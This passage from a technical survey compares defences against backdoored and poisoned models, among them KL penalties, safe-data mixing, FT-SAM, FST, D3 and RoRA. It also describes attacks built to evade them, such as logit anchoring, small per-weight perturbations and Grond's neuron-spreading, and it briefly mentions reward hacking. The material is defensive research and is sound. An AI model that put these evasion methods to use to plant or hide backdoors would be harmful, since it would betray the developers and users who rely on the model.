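| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.29% | 22.73% | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 23.50% | 22.10% | 15.38% | 53.43% |
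| 0.03 | 18.38% | 19.57% | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 2.96% | 9.20% | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.63% | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.79% |

Kaczér and colleagues consider it a strength of a defence if the model still gives the harmful answers it was trained to give within the subject, because this means customers can still teach it new behaviour. A backdoor defender would want normal answers to questions from the training subject, which are the closest equivalent here to triggered inputs. By that standard, the selected safe data failed, because they left the trained behaviour almost intact. The KL penalty with λ = 0.1 left between 38% and 69% of it, depending on the subject, and raising λ to 0.3 removed most of what remained.

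Even at λ = 0.1, the KL penalty could block useful learning completely. In one test, the model had to learn arithmetic with redefined operators, such as plus and times swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three redefined versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, the same as before training. The selected safe data did not prevent learning, with accuracies of 33% to 38%.

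The KL penalty did no harm on questions about texts in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. This is plausibly because the reference model is confident about ordinary arithmetic, so contradicting it incurs a large penalty, but is less certain about Faroese. The arithmetic task was also unfamiliar, but unlike the Faroese questions, it required the model to reverse something it had already learned.

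In a reinforcement-learning test on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell as λ increased. It was 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% with λ = 0.1, 78.3% with λ = 0.3 and 61.3% with λ = 1, which is below the model's 66.3% before training.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that mixing in selected safe data is the best method. Its advantage was less clear in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the KL penalty did better than 5% selected data on three of the four subjects. With 50% selected data, the misaligned share fell below 0.5% on every subject, but the extra computation needed for training grows with the amount of data. Most of the comparisons rest on a single run, and none shows whether the protection lasts once the penalty ends.

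Penalising a narrower part of the output can preserve more task accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained models on number sequences written by a misaligned model, which passed on some of its misbehaviour. Without a defence, 29.55% of answers were misaligned. A KL penalty reduced this to 26.3% at λ = 0.5 and 3.6% at λ = 5, but the loss of task accuracy grew from 0.7 to 12.3 points. Penalising only a measured shift in the model's probabilities towards the unwanted trait reduced misaligned answers to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy. To measure that shift, Liu and colleagues needed a prompt that produces the trait, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor does not have.

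### When the penalty never covers triggered inputs

The KL penalty and the constraint on first tokens worked on training data that included the harmful examples. A defender may instead compute the penalty on a trusted set of clean prompts, but matching outputs on those prompts is weak evidence of how the model will behave when a trigger appears. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between behaviour with and without a trigger in models that generate text by filling in masked words. With one attack, the backdoored models gave the attacker's output on 87% to 100% of triggered prompts. On the same prompts without the trigger, the rate was 4% or less, except in one setting where it was 18% because the model ordinarily answers some harmful requests. Attackers can deliberately widen this gap by anchoring the model's outputs on clean inputs, as Zhang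 and colleagues did.

The mathematics of small changes leads to the same conclusion. Close to the reference weights, the KL divergence is approximately

½ · (w − w₀)ᵀ F (w − w₀)

where F is the Fisher information, computed on the inputs that the penalty covers. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, a KL penalty has the same weakness as elastic weight consolidation and leaves directions that affect only triggered behaviour almost free.

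A penalty can affect how a model handles inputs that the penalty does not cover. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied LDIFS to satellite images alone, it also preserved the model's features on everyday photographs and traffic signs. But nothing in the satellite data trained the model to change its response to traffic signs, whereas poisoned examples directly train it to change its response to the trigger.

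*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies why behaviour learned under one system prompt sometimes spreads to others. It uses a KL penalty to preserve the model's behaviour under a reference prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, this penalty kept the new behaviour within the context where the model learned it. Because a trigger is also a context, this is indirect evidence that a similar penalty could confine a backdoor to its trigger without removing it. A defender who tested only ordinary prompts would then see an improvement while the backdoor still worked.

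The penalty worked better in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a task's scoring, from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested. One possible reason is that a model in reinforcement learning has to discover the cheat for itself, whereas supervised examples demonstrate it directly.

Mixing in safe data has a similar weakness. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code, 22.3% were misaligned. They note that the best defence in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison is also a form of data mixing, so it may hide misbehaviour in the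 same way. They did not test KL penalties.

Clean data can even help create a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers trained a small image classifier on 500 poisoned digits, which carried a patch and the label 7. The network learned to treat the patch as a trigger on other digits only after the researchers added correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. It then classified 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although none of those digits had appeared in the poisoned data. The clean examples apparently taught the network that the patch separated a 7 from everything else.

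A defender repairing a suspect model usually has only clean examples. Distilling a clean teacher's outputs on those examples leaves the same gap, because matching even a perfect teacher on clean inputs doesn't necessarily change how the model responds to triggered ones. The removal method in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* does not need a separate clean model, because it uses the suspect model's own answers to trigger-free inputs as the teacher. This works only if the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, as it did in nearly all of the measurements.

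## The case for moving away from the suspect weights

A defender who has only a suspect model and a few clean examples still knows the suspect weights. Fine-tuning on clean data tends to stop too close to those weights, so the defender can add a reward for moving further away. Distance is a suitable quantity to reward because the defender can measure it without knowing the trigger.

Wei and colleagues give an approximate reason why distance should help. The attacker trained the model until the backdoor loss was low, so they assume that the suspect weights, w_B, lie at a minimum of that loss. If the defender moves the weights by t times some change Δ, the backdoor loss rises by about

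(t²/2) · ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian of the backdoor loss at w_B. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the rise, and a large enough movement should stop the backdoor working. The exception is a change Δ in directions that the backdoor does not depend on, where the rise is zero at any distance.

### Disturbing the neurons that fine-tuning leaves alone

Zhu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activation changed when they added the trigger to an image. The neurons that reacted most tended to have the largest weights, and ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the size of those weights in any of ten attacks. Their method, FT-SAM, disturbs large weights more than small ones. It minimises the highest clean loss that the model can reach under a small disturbance e:

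min over w of [ max over e of L(w + e) ], with Σᵢ (eᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

At each step, FT-SAM finds the perturbation to the weights that most increases the loss on clean examples. The defender sets ρ, which limits the perturbation relative to the size of each weight. FT-SAM then calculates the gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the unperturbed ones. The perturbed model fits the clean examples less well, so the gradients are much larger than in ordinary fine-tuning, especially for the neurons that react to the trigger.

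With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned and 5% of the clean data available for repair, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks from 95.71% to 2.47%. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 38.81%. Average clean accuracy after FT-SAM was 92.10%, slightly above the backdoored models' 91.24%. On the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset, FT-SAM reduced ASR from 89.64% to 1.16%, but accuracy also fell by about four points.

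Zhu and colleagues found that most values of ρ between 1 and 8 worked, although small values could leave part of a difficult backdoor. Min and colleagues had more trouble with a simplified version of the method. They poisoned only 0.3% to 5% of the data and raised ρ from 2 to 8 because the original setting was too weak, yet the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 22.09%. The strength of the trigger also matters. After FT-SAM, the blended trigger's ASR was 4.91% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 11.61% in Wei and colleagues' tests, where the trigger image was twice as opaque.

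FT-SAM never measures the distance from w_B. It moves the model away only as a side effect of looking for weights that tolerate disturbance.

### Feature Shift Tuning

Min and colleagues push the model away directly, but only in its final layer, the classifier that turns internal features into labels. Write v for the classifier's weights and v_B for their values in the suspect model. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) replaces the classifier with random weights and then trains the whole network to minimise

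L(w) + α · ⟨v, v_B⟩, with ‖v‖ = ‖v_B‖

The inner product ⟨v, v_B⟩ multiplies the two sets of weights entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when they point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. If the norm of v were not fixed, training could lower the loss indefinitely by making v larger in the direction opposite to v_B.

With the norm fixed, this objective is the ordinary drift penalty with its sign reversed. Expanding the squared distance gives

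α · ⟨v, v_B⟩ = constant − (α/2) · ‖v − v_B‖²

so FST amounts to a penalty strength of λ = −α on the classifier weights. In the quadratic model, a direction with curvature h then keeps h/(h − α) of its movement instead of h/(h + λ). With α = 0.2, a direction of curvature 1 moves 25% further than it would without the penalty. In directions where h is below α there is no minimum, and the weights keep moving until the fixed norm or a rising clean loss stops them. The reversed penalty therefore has the greatest effect in directions that clean data leave flat, which is where the backdoor is likely to be.

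Min and colleagues also tested simpler ways of changing the network, and comparing them helps show what the penalty adds. The figures below are averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10, each tested at two poisoning rates, 1% and 0.5% of the data.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Retrain the classifier only | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.61% | 74.36% |
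| Random new classifier, then fine-tune everything | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| Random new classifier, frozen, then fine-tune the rest | 91.81% | 15.11% |
| FST | 93.30% | 0.36% |

Randomly initialising the classifier already puts the final layer far from v_B, but fine-tuning the whole network from there left more than half of the ASR. Freezing the random classifier worked much better, probably because the earlier layers then had to produce different features to match it. FST has a similar effect without fixing the classifier at random values, so it loses less accuracy. A result on another network, VGG19, supports this explanation. Pushing away only the last layer of its multi-layer classifier failed to remove the backdoor, but pushing away the whole classifier worked.

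Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FST reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 87.81% to 0.52% and accuracy from 94.06% to 93.07%. On German traffic signs, ASR fell from 82.13% to 0.41% and accuracy from 97.40% to 96.17%. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 brought ASR below 5%, and larger values lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Fifty clean images were enough to keep overall ASR below 2%.

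### Distance-Driven Detoxification

Wei and colleagues turn the problem round. Their method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), looks for the weights furthest from the suspect model that still have a clean loss of at most ε. In practice it minimises

−‖v − v_B‖ + λ · max(0, L(w) − ε), with ‖v‖ = ‖v_B‖

Here λ multiplies the penalty for excess clean loss, not the distance, so a larger λ weakens the push away from the suspect weights. Fixing the norm prevents a trivial solution. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by ten would move them a long way without changing which label scores highest, so the backdoor would remain.

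With ε = 0.1 and λ = 10, D3 reduced the average attack success rate over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.91% to 0.46%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 38.86% and FT-SAM to 3.91%. D3's clean accuracy was 91.93%, slightly below FT-SAM's 92.46%. D3 also worked when the attacker had poisoned from 1% to 50% of the data, and when the defender used synthetic images instead of real clean ones.

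Changing λ produced the following averages over three attacks:

| λ | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR for the blended trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.02% | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 92.12% | 0.34% | 0.22% |
| 20 | 92.40% | 0.89% | 1.17% |
| 30 | 92.42% | 2.27% | 4.28% |
| 40 | 92.49% | 9.40% | 23.36% |

Raising λ from 10 to 40 increases accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but the blended backdoor partly returns. A defender who tuned λ on clean accuracy alone would choose the worst setting in the table. ε matters less. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduces average ASR from 0.84% to 0.18% and accuracy from 92.29% to 91.88%.

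The best evidence that explicit distance helps comes from attackers who prepare for it. Wei and colleagues tested backdoored models trained to lie in a wide, flat region of low loss, so that a repair has further to go. In the flattest case, the ASRs after each defence were:

| Defence | BadNets trigger | Blended trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.24% | 82.17% |
| FT-SAM | 54.79% | 91.93% |
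| FST | 4.01% | 12.64% |
| D3 | 1.24% | 2.74% |

FT-SAM, which moves the model away from the suspect weights only indirectly, failed as a defence. FST and D3, which reward distance from those weights, mostly succeeded, with clean accuracy around 91%.

### Which direction to move in

FST and D3 succeed where random noise failed in the test of 1,000 noisy copies, probably because they push one layer away from its suspect weights and let training on clean data adapt the rest of the network to the change. Wei and colleagues tried this on ten layers of the same network, one at a time, and it worked on all of them. Accuracy fell most when they pushed a middle layer.

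A defender can also try to find the direction that matters. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes Path-Aware Minimization, which uses a separate method to reconstruct likely triggered examples and so obtain a path from the suspect model along which the backdoor weakens. If W is the model under repair, each update uses the gradient at a point a distance ρ back towards the suspect weights:

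W + ρ · (w_B − W)/‖w_B − W‖

The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the gradient is larger and moves W further along the path. The aim is to make the repair survive later training, but the defence now depends on how well the reconstructed examples resemble the real ones.

### Why LoRA fails to overwrite a backdoor

Many developers never move far from a downloaded model, because they fine-tune it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small update, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

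W′ = W + s · BA

The number s scales the update. If W contains a backdoor, all of it is still there after training, and the update has to outweigh it.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, planted backdoors in three pre-trained language models and then fine-tuned them on clean data from other datasets. The triggers were a rare word or a fixed sentence. After LoRA fine-tuning, the attack success rate was between 84% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and dataset. Luong and Chen argue that the backdoors survive mainly because the LoRA update is too weak and points the wrong way, rather than because a low-rank update can change too few directions, which is the usual explanation.

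They measure strength by the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input. Let σ_W be this value for the frozen weights and σ_BA for the update. Suppose that, on a triggered input, the frozen weights favour the attacker's label by aσ_W, and the update favours the correct label by at least s·b·σ_BA. The number b is positive only if the update supports the clean task more than the trigger disturbs it. The correct label then wins when

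s > (a/b) · (σ_W/σ_BA)

If a equals b and the frozen matrix is 20 times as strong as the update, s has to exceed 20. The paper's proposition treats a as a minimum, but the guarantee needs the actual value or a maximum, since a stronger backdoor would need a larger s. The proposition also covers only a single linear layer. Still, Luong and Chen saw the predicted threshold when they scaled up a finished LoRA update in LLaMA. ASR stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. Scaling up the update moves the model further along the line from the suspect weights to the fine-tuned ones. This also had a limit, since a scale of 128 reduced clean accuracy.

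Their remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways:

1. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the frozen weights, so that the update has to learn more of the clean task itself.
2. It penalises overlap between the update and the singular directions of the frozen matrix.
3. After training, it scales each layer's update until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen weights.

The table gives ASR after clean fine-tuning on film-review sentiment (SST-2), customer reviews (CR) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA).

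| Model and trigger | Method | SST-2 | CR | CoLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, rare word | Full fine-tuning | 33.66% | 99.58% | 100% |
| | LoRA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | RoRA | 2.31% | 4.37% | 30.24% |
| BERT, sentence | Full fine-tuning | 68.24% | 27.72% | 100% |
| | LoRA | 100% | 84.20% | 100% |
| | RoRA | 10.45% | 1.46% | 60.06% |

RoRA's clean accuracy was within about three points of full fine-tuning in these tests. It had serious failures on CoLA, including in RoBERTa, where the sentence trigger still worked 74.90% of the time. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it also left the attack success rate above 98% on CoLA in every model. Being free to move away from the suspect weights is therefore not enough unless the training objective pushes the model to do so.

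Most of RoRA's benefit comes from dropping frozen weights. On SST-2, this step alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for the sentence trigger in LLaMA to 12.76%, while the overlap penalty alone left it at 98.35%. The results depend on the dropout rate. With the rare-word trigger in LLaMA, a rate of 5% left ASR at 54.13%, and a rate of 30% reduced accuracy to 88.63% and raised ASR sharply. Moving in directions that the original weights do not use is a weak defence by itself, so the update also has to take over part of the task.

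### Protecting clean knowledge while the rest moves

The suspect weights also contain everything useful the model has learned, so moving away from them can reduce accuracy. The loss is small on CIFAR-10 but grows with larger pre-trained models. On Tiny ImageNet, FST reduced the accuracy of a pre-trained Swin Transformer from 85.22% to 79.67%, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that the pre-trained features need better protection. D3 lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by between two and three points on the same dataset. A defender accepts this loss even if the model never had a backdoor.

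REFIT, a watermark-removal method from Chen and colleagues, is a compromise. It uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to limit changes to the weights that matter for clean accuracy, while a high learning rate moves the rest. One of the watermarks it removed was the word "TEST" blended into an image, which made the model give a chosen label.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to choose the learning rate without knowing the hidden behaviour. They started with a tiny rate and doubled it every 20 epochs. Once the rate was high enough, each doubling made training and test accuracy fall and then recover. The watermark kept fading throughout, because the clean data could restore only the clean task. They therefore recommend starting at a rate that visibly lowers accuracy in the first few steps but still lets it recover. This fall and recovery is a more useful guide than final clean accuracy,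 which would mislead a defender tuning D3.

To make up for scarce data, they also collected unlabelled images and labelled them with the watermarked model's predictions. The table shows clean accuracy after the pattern watermark was removed. ImageNet32 is a version of ImageNet with small images.

| Labelled data available | Watermarked model | Trained from scratch | High learning rate | With EWC | With self-labelled images |
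| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 93.23% | 87.40% | 92.12% | 92.90% | 92.80% |
| 20% of CIFAR-100 | 73.83% | 56.72% | 68.88% | 71.80% | 71.97% |
| 10% of ImageNet32 | 60.26% | 36.06% | 51.05% | 53.59% | 55.98% |

Using both additions on ImageNet32 raised accuracy to 56.81%. The comparison with training from scratch shows how much clean knowledge survives even after the weights have moved far enough to lose the watermark. Chen and colleagues counted the watermark as removed if it worked on no more than 20% of its test images for CIFAR-10, 10% for CIFAR-100 and 3% for ImageNet32. They chose these limits so that models without the watermark would not exceed them, but a defender against backdoors might want a stricter standard.

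Self-labelling can preserve the behaviour that the defender wants to remove if training imitates the suspect model too closely, even on images without the watermark. When Chen and colleagues trained on the watermarked model's full output probabilities instead of its single best label, more of the watermark tended to survive.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, use a different test to choose which weights to move. They train a copy of the suspect model to get clean examples wrong and record which neurons change most. These tend to be the same neurons that change when the copy unlearns real triggered examples. They then set the most-changed weights of those neurons to zero in the original model and fine-tune it on clean data. They found that ordinary fine-tuning at this stage could restore the backdoor,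 so they add a penalty on the size of the gradient.

### Staying close to one model and moving away from another

A defender who has both a clean reference w₀ and a suspect model w_B can stay close to the first and move away from the second at the same time. On the straight line between them, every step towards w₀ is a step away from w_B. Suppose the defender penalises squared distance from w₀ with strength λ and rewards squared distance from w_B with a smaller strength μ. Where the clean loss is flat, the two terms balance at

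w₀ + μ/(λ − μ) · (w₀ − w_B)

With λ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the model overshoots the clean reference by a quarter of the distance between the clean and suspect models. The reward for distance adds little here, because the pull towards w₀ would already have removed the backdoor. The reward also moves the model past weights that the defender trusts.

The two prescriptions contradict each other only when they refer to the same model. When both are applied to a downloaded model, L2-SP penalises distance from its original weights, while D3 rewards it. L2-SP preserves useful knowledge along with any backdoor, as continual-learning penalties can, whereas D3 gives up some of that knowledge for a good chance of removing the backdoor. EWC eases the conflict by holding some of the suspect weights in place and freeing others, but it relies on the backdoor and the clean task using different weights.

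## How far from a clean model a backdoor has to lie

A limit on drift can block a backdoor without blocking useful learning only if the backdoor needs more drift than the useful learning. If it needs less, any limit loose enough for the task also allows the backdoor. Much of the evidence comes from attackers who deliberately kept their backdoored models close to clean ones.

### A small change to every weight

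In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Goel, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a trained model by changing each weight by at most a small amount, ε. They imagined an attacker who alters a published model and hides the changes among the rounding errors from storing weights at lower precision.

This limit applies to each weight separately, so it is not the same as a limit on L2 distance. In a network with a million weights, changing every weight by 0.005 produces an L2 distance of 5.

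The image tests used CIFAR-10, with a black patch in the corner as the trigger. Before the attack, ResNet-20 had a clean accuracy of 91.48% and the deeper ResNet-56 had 93.27%. A model that guessed at random would give the attacker's answer 10% of the time.

| Network | Limit per weight (ε) | ASR | Clean accuracy | L2 drift as a share of the original weights' norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
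| ResNet-20 | 0.002 | 18.11% | 86.82% | 1.76% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 90.62% | 87.27% | 4.20% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 99.78% | 89.76% | 6.88% |
| ResNet-20 | none | 99.98% | 90.21% | 9.14% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 75.39% | 89.34% | 2.90% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 99.92% | 91.95% | 5.65% |
| ResNet-56 | none | 99.99% | 92.89% | 13.02% |

In ResNet-56, the attacker could cut the drift by more than half with almost no loss. The tightest limit stopped most of the backdoor in ResNet-20 but not in ResNet-56. Garg and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are more vulnerable when ε, the limit on how far each weight can move, is small. However, the same ε also lets a larger network move further in total.

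In ResNet-20, the two tightest limits on the backdoored model's distance from the clean model lowered clean accuracy by more than four points, which a user who knew what accuracy to expect would notice. The drop shrank as the limit loosened.

Small text classifiers were easier to attack. With ε = 0.01, the ASR was between 92% and 100% for two kinds of network on three datasets, and the L2 drift was about 0.5% for one kind and 2.4% for the other. With ε = 0.001, the ASR was between 52% and 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. A tight enough limit therefore stops this attack, but these experiments do not show whether a model could learn anything useful within that limit.

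### Why a backdoor should exist nearby

The 2021 paper on anchoring by Zhang and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect backdoors close to clean weights. As in their approximation of drift, g is the gradient of the loss on poisoned examples at the clean weights w₀, and H is the Hessian of the clean loss. Suppose the backdoor works once the loss on poisoned examples has fallen by ΔL. Then, to a first approximation, some backdoored model w satisfies

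‖w − w₀‖ ≤ ΔL / (‖g‖ · cos θ)

where θ is the angle between g and H⁻¹g. The poisoned examples push the weights along −H⁻¹g, whereas the loss on those examples falls fastest along −g. If the two directions agree, cos θ is 1 and the weights take the shortest route to the backdoor. If the clean data force a detour, cos θ is smaller and the distance grows.

For example, if the loss has to fall by 2, the gradient has length 10 and cos θ is 0.5, there is a backdoor within a distance of 0.4. A strong trigger makes the gradient longer, and putting it on features that hardly vary in clean data brings the two directions closer together, so a small drift is enough for such a backdoor.

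The formula treats the loss on poisoned examples as falling at a constant rate. In practice the loss falls more slowly as the model learns the backdoor, so the real distance may be longer. A defender also needs a distance below which no backdoor can exist, and the formula doesn't provide one. The bound m/K from the case for staying near a clean model does, but in a deep network it is probably too small to use.

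Zhang and colleagues also explain why training finds the nearby backdoor. They rely on an earlier finding that the number of steps needed to reach a minimum grows exponentially with its distance from the starting weights. Training that begins at clean weights therefore reaches a nearby backdoored minimum long before a distant one, and theory suggests it seldom leaves that minimum.

### What happened when an attacker penalised drift

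To measure these distances, Zhang and colleagues started from a ResNet-34 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 94.72% accuracy. The attacker had 640 training images, a poisoning rate of 50% and a five-pixel trigger. The attacker trained for 2,000 steps, either with no penalty or with one of four penalties, and chose λ for each penalty.

| Attacker's penalty | λ | ASR | Clean accuracy | L2 distance from the clean model |
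| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 97.63% | 93.58% | 1.510 |
| L2 distance | 0.5 | 93.48% | 93.68% | 0.879 |
| EWC | 0.1 | 95.20% | 93.81% | 1.420 |
| L1 distance | 0.0002 | 97.67% | 93.89% | 1.449 |
| Logit anchoring | 2 | 97.28% | 94.41% | 1.331 |

The L1 penalty adds up the absolute changes in the weights, which favours changing only a few of them. Logit anchoring penalises changes in the model's logits (the raw scores for each class) on clean images.

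The L2 penalty reduced the distance from the clean model by 42% but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only about four percentage points. A hard limit on the distance gave similar results. The ASR was 94.83% with a limit of 0.9 and 90.93% with a limit of 0.8, and clean accuracy stayed just below 93.8% in both cases. Unlike Garg and colleagues' small network, this network did not become less accurate when the attacker kept it closer to the clean model.

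If the attacker sets no limit on drift, the backdoored model therefore ends up almost twice as far from the clean model as the attack requires. A defender who sees that backdoored copies of this network usually lie about 1.5 from the clean model might set a limit of 1, but that would stop hardly any of these backdoors.

Logit anchoring kept clean accuracy within about 0.3 points of the original model and reduced the average KL divergence from the clean model's outputs on clean images from 0.071 to 0.014. When the attacker had the full training set, anchoring brought the outputs closer to the clean model's, reducing the divergence from 0.051 to 0.023, but moved the weights slightly further away, from a distance of 2.109 to 2.233.

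Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoored models from random starting weights on the full training set. Without a penalty, the trained model was 44.10 away from the clean model and had an attack success rate of 99.57%. Two clean networks trained from different random weights also usually end up far apart, so this large distance is not a sign of the backdoor.

With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.05, training from random weights ended 1.448 from the clean model, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.89%. The penalty removed about 97% of the distance but lowered the ASR by less than two points. This was not a repair, because the training data were still poisoned, but it shows that a penalty strong enough to bring a randomly initialised model close to the clean one can still fail to prevent a backdoor.

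Zhang and colleagues varied the attacker's λ from 0.00001 to 100 on image models. A larger λ preserved more of the clean model's behaviour, but only very large values harmed the backdoor.

### Whether a defender could choose a larger λ

These experiments are relevant to defence because they measure how a penalty affects a backdoor, but they do not test a defence. Zhang and colleagues reported each method at the λ that gave the highest sum of clean accuracy and ASR. That choice suits an attacker but not a defender, who would accept some loss of accuracy to lower ASR. The experiments also used a poisoning rate of 50%, which few defenders would face.

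The L2 penalty reduced the distance from the clean model to 58% of its unpenalised value. As a rough estimate, reducing it to 10% would take a penalty about 12.5 times as strong, assuming all the movement lay in one direction of the quadratic model. The distance would then be about 0.15, well below the smallest limit in these tests, and the backdoor might fail there.

The same penalty would also leave only 10% of any useful movement with the same curvature, and the heavy poisoning probably gave the backdoor high curvature here. A larger λ is therefore more promising against a customer who poisons a little of the data than against one who controls much of it.

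The experiments cannot show how much the larger λ hinders learning, because the clean model had nothing new to learn. It already classified CIFAR-10, so an infinitely strong penalty would have blocked the backdoor and kept the model's full 94.72% accuracy. In real fine-tuning, the defender wants the model to change, and a penalty can prevent that. In *Lisa*'s tests, for example, a penalty without safety data kept a language model from learning school mathematics at all.

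To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same clean model on a new task, with and without poison, and record the smallest drift at which it learns the task and the smallest at which it learns the backdoor. The *Safety Anchor* experiment comes closest. In it, the model learned harmful behaviour with less than half the drift it needed for an ordinary task, but that behaviour had no trigger.

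Defenders who receive a finished model are in a weaker position because they do not set λ, and an attacker can apply a penalty to make the model look harmless. Garg et al. and Zhang et al. have shown that, for these defenders, a small distance from a known clean model is not evidence of safety.

### Nearby backdoors are harder to repair

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove three of the CIFAR-10 backdoors, using 2,000 clean images and 400 training steps. One backdoor was in the distant model, which was trained from random weights. The other two were in models trained from the clean model, one without a penalty and one with logit anchoring.

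Ordinary fine-tuning removed the distant backdoor completely, removed the unanchored nearby one only partly, and failed to remove the anchored one. Neural Attention Distillation, a stronger method that fine-tunes the suspect model under the guidance of a separate clean network (here another ResNet-34), also removed the distant backdoor completely.

The two versions of the paper differ on how well distillation removed the nearby backdoors. The first, from September 2021, describes their removal as almost complete. The revised version, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2022, gives a remaining ASR of about 20% for both. The revised figure is the better one to rely on, and it means that distillation from a trusted teacher greatly weakened the backdoors but did not eliminate them.

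Detection followed a similar pattern. One test flags models that are unusually confident about images of random noise. It easily identified the distant model but neither of the nearby ones.

If a limit on drift during training fails to stop a backdoor, the backdoored model will be close to the clean weights, where fine-tuning and some detectors work worst. However, the comparison between distant and nearby models does not isolate the effect of distance. The distant model was trained from random weights on the full dataset with a much higher initial learning rate, while the nearby ones were made by briefly adjusting a finished model. Any of these differences could affect how well the backdoor resists removal.

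The finding is consistent with the success of methods that push a model away from suspect weights, because those methods use more than the clean loss to move the model.

### Backdoors spread over many neurons

A backdoor can stand out in the weights by being concentrated in a few neurons, as well as by its distance from a clean model. Defenders can find and remove those neurons even without a clean model to compare against. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 known attacks on image classifiers against 17 defences. Many of the attacks used invisible triggers or internal features that resembled those of ordinary images, but each failed against at least one defence that examines or alters the weights.

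To find out why, they measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger appears. In the backdoored models, a few neurons reacted far more than the rest. Disabling those neurons removed the backdoor in each of the ten attacks they examined this way and kept clean accuracy high. A defender cannot use this measurement directly, because it requires the trigger, but pruning and fine-tuning methods often affect the same neurons.

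Xu and colleagues then built an attack called Grond that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned. FT-SAM disturbs large weights during fine-tuning, and FST pushes the final layer away from its values in the suspect model.

| Attack | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | FST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
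| BadNets | 100% | 43.96% | 2.84% | 13.10% |
| Blended trigger | 100% | 99.61% | 1.73% | 100% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 92.91% | 23.98% | 54.22% |
| Grond | 98.04% | 94.28% | 80.07% | 99.92% |

FT-SAM left none of the 12 earlier attacks with an attack success rate (ASR) above 24%, but Grond kept about four fifths of its ASR. Much of Grond's resistance comes from spreading the backdoor. With the same trigger but no spreading, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 51.77%. In another network, InceptionNeXt, the ASR after FT-SAM was 2.37% without spreading and 92.02% with it.

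The FST results weaken the case for moving away from suspect weights. Min and colleagues, who proposed FST, reported an average ASR of 0.52% on CIFAR-10, but in these tests it failed completely against Grond and the blended trigger. Differences in the training settings may explain part of the gap. The 17 defences did not include D3, which looks for the furthest weights with a low clean loss.

Random changes to the model did not remove the backdoor either. Xu and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to part of a Grond model until clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%. The ASR was then 99.74%, slightly higher than before.

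In Grond, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly individual neurons stood out, not the total distance from a clean model, so the paper does not show that a backdoor can lie closer to one. The two measures can vary independently. For example, changing one weight by 1 produces an L2 distance of 1, and so does changing 10,000 weights by 0.01 each. A drift penalty is the same in both cases, so it gives an attacker no reason to concentrate the backdoor where a defender could find it.

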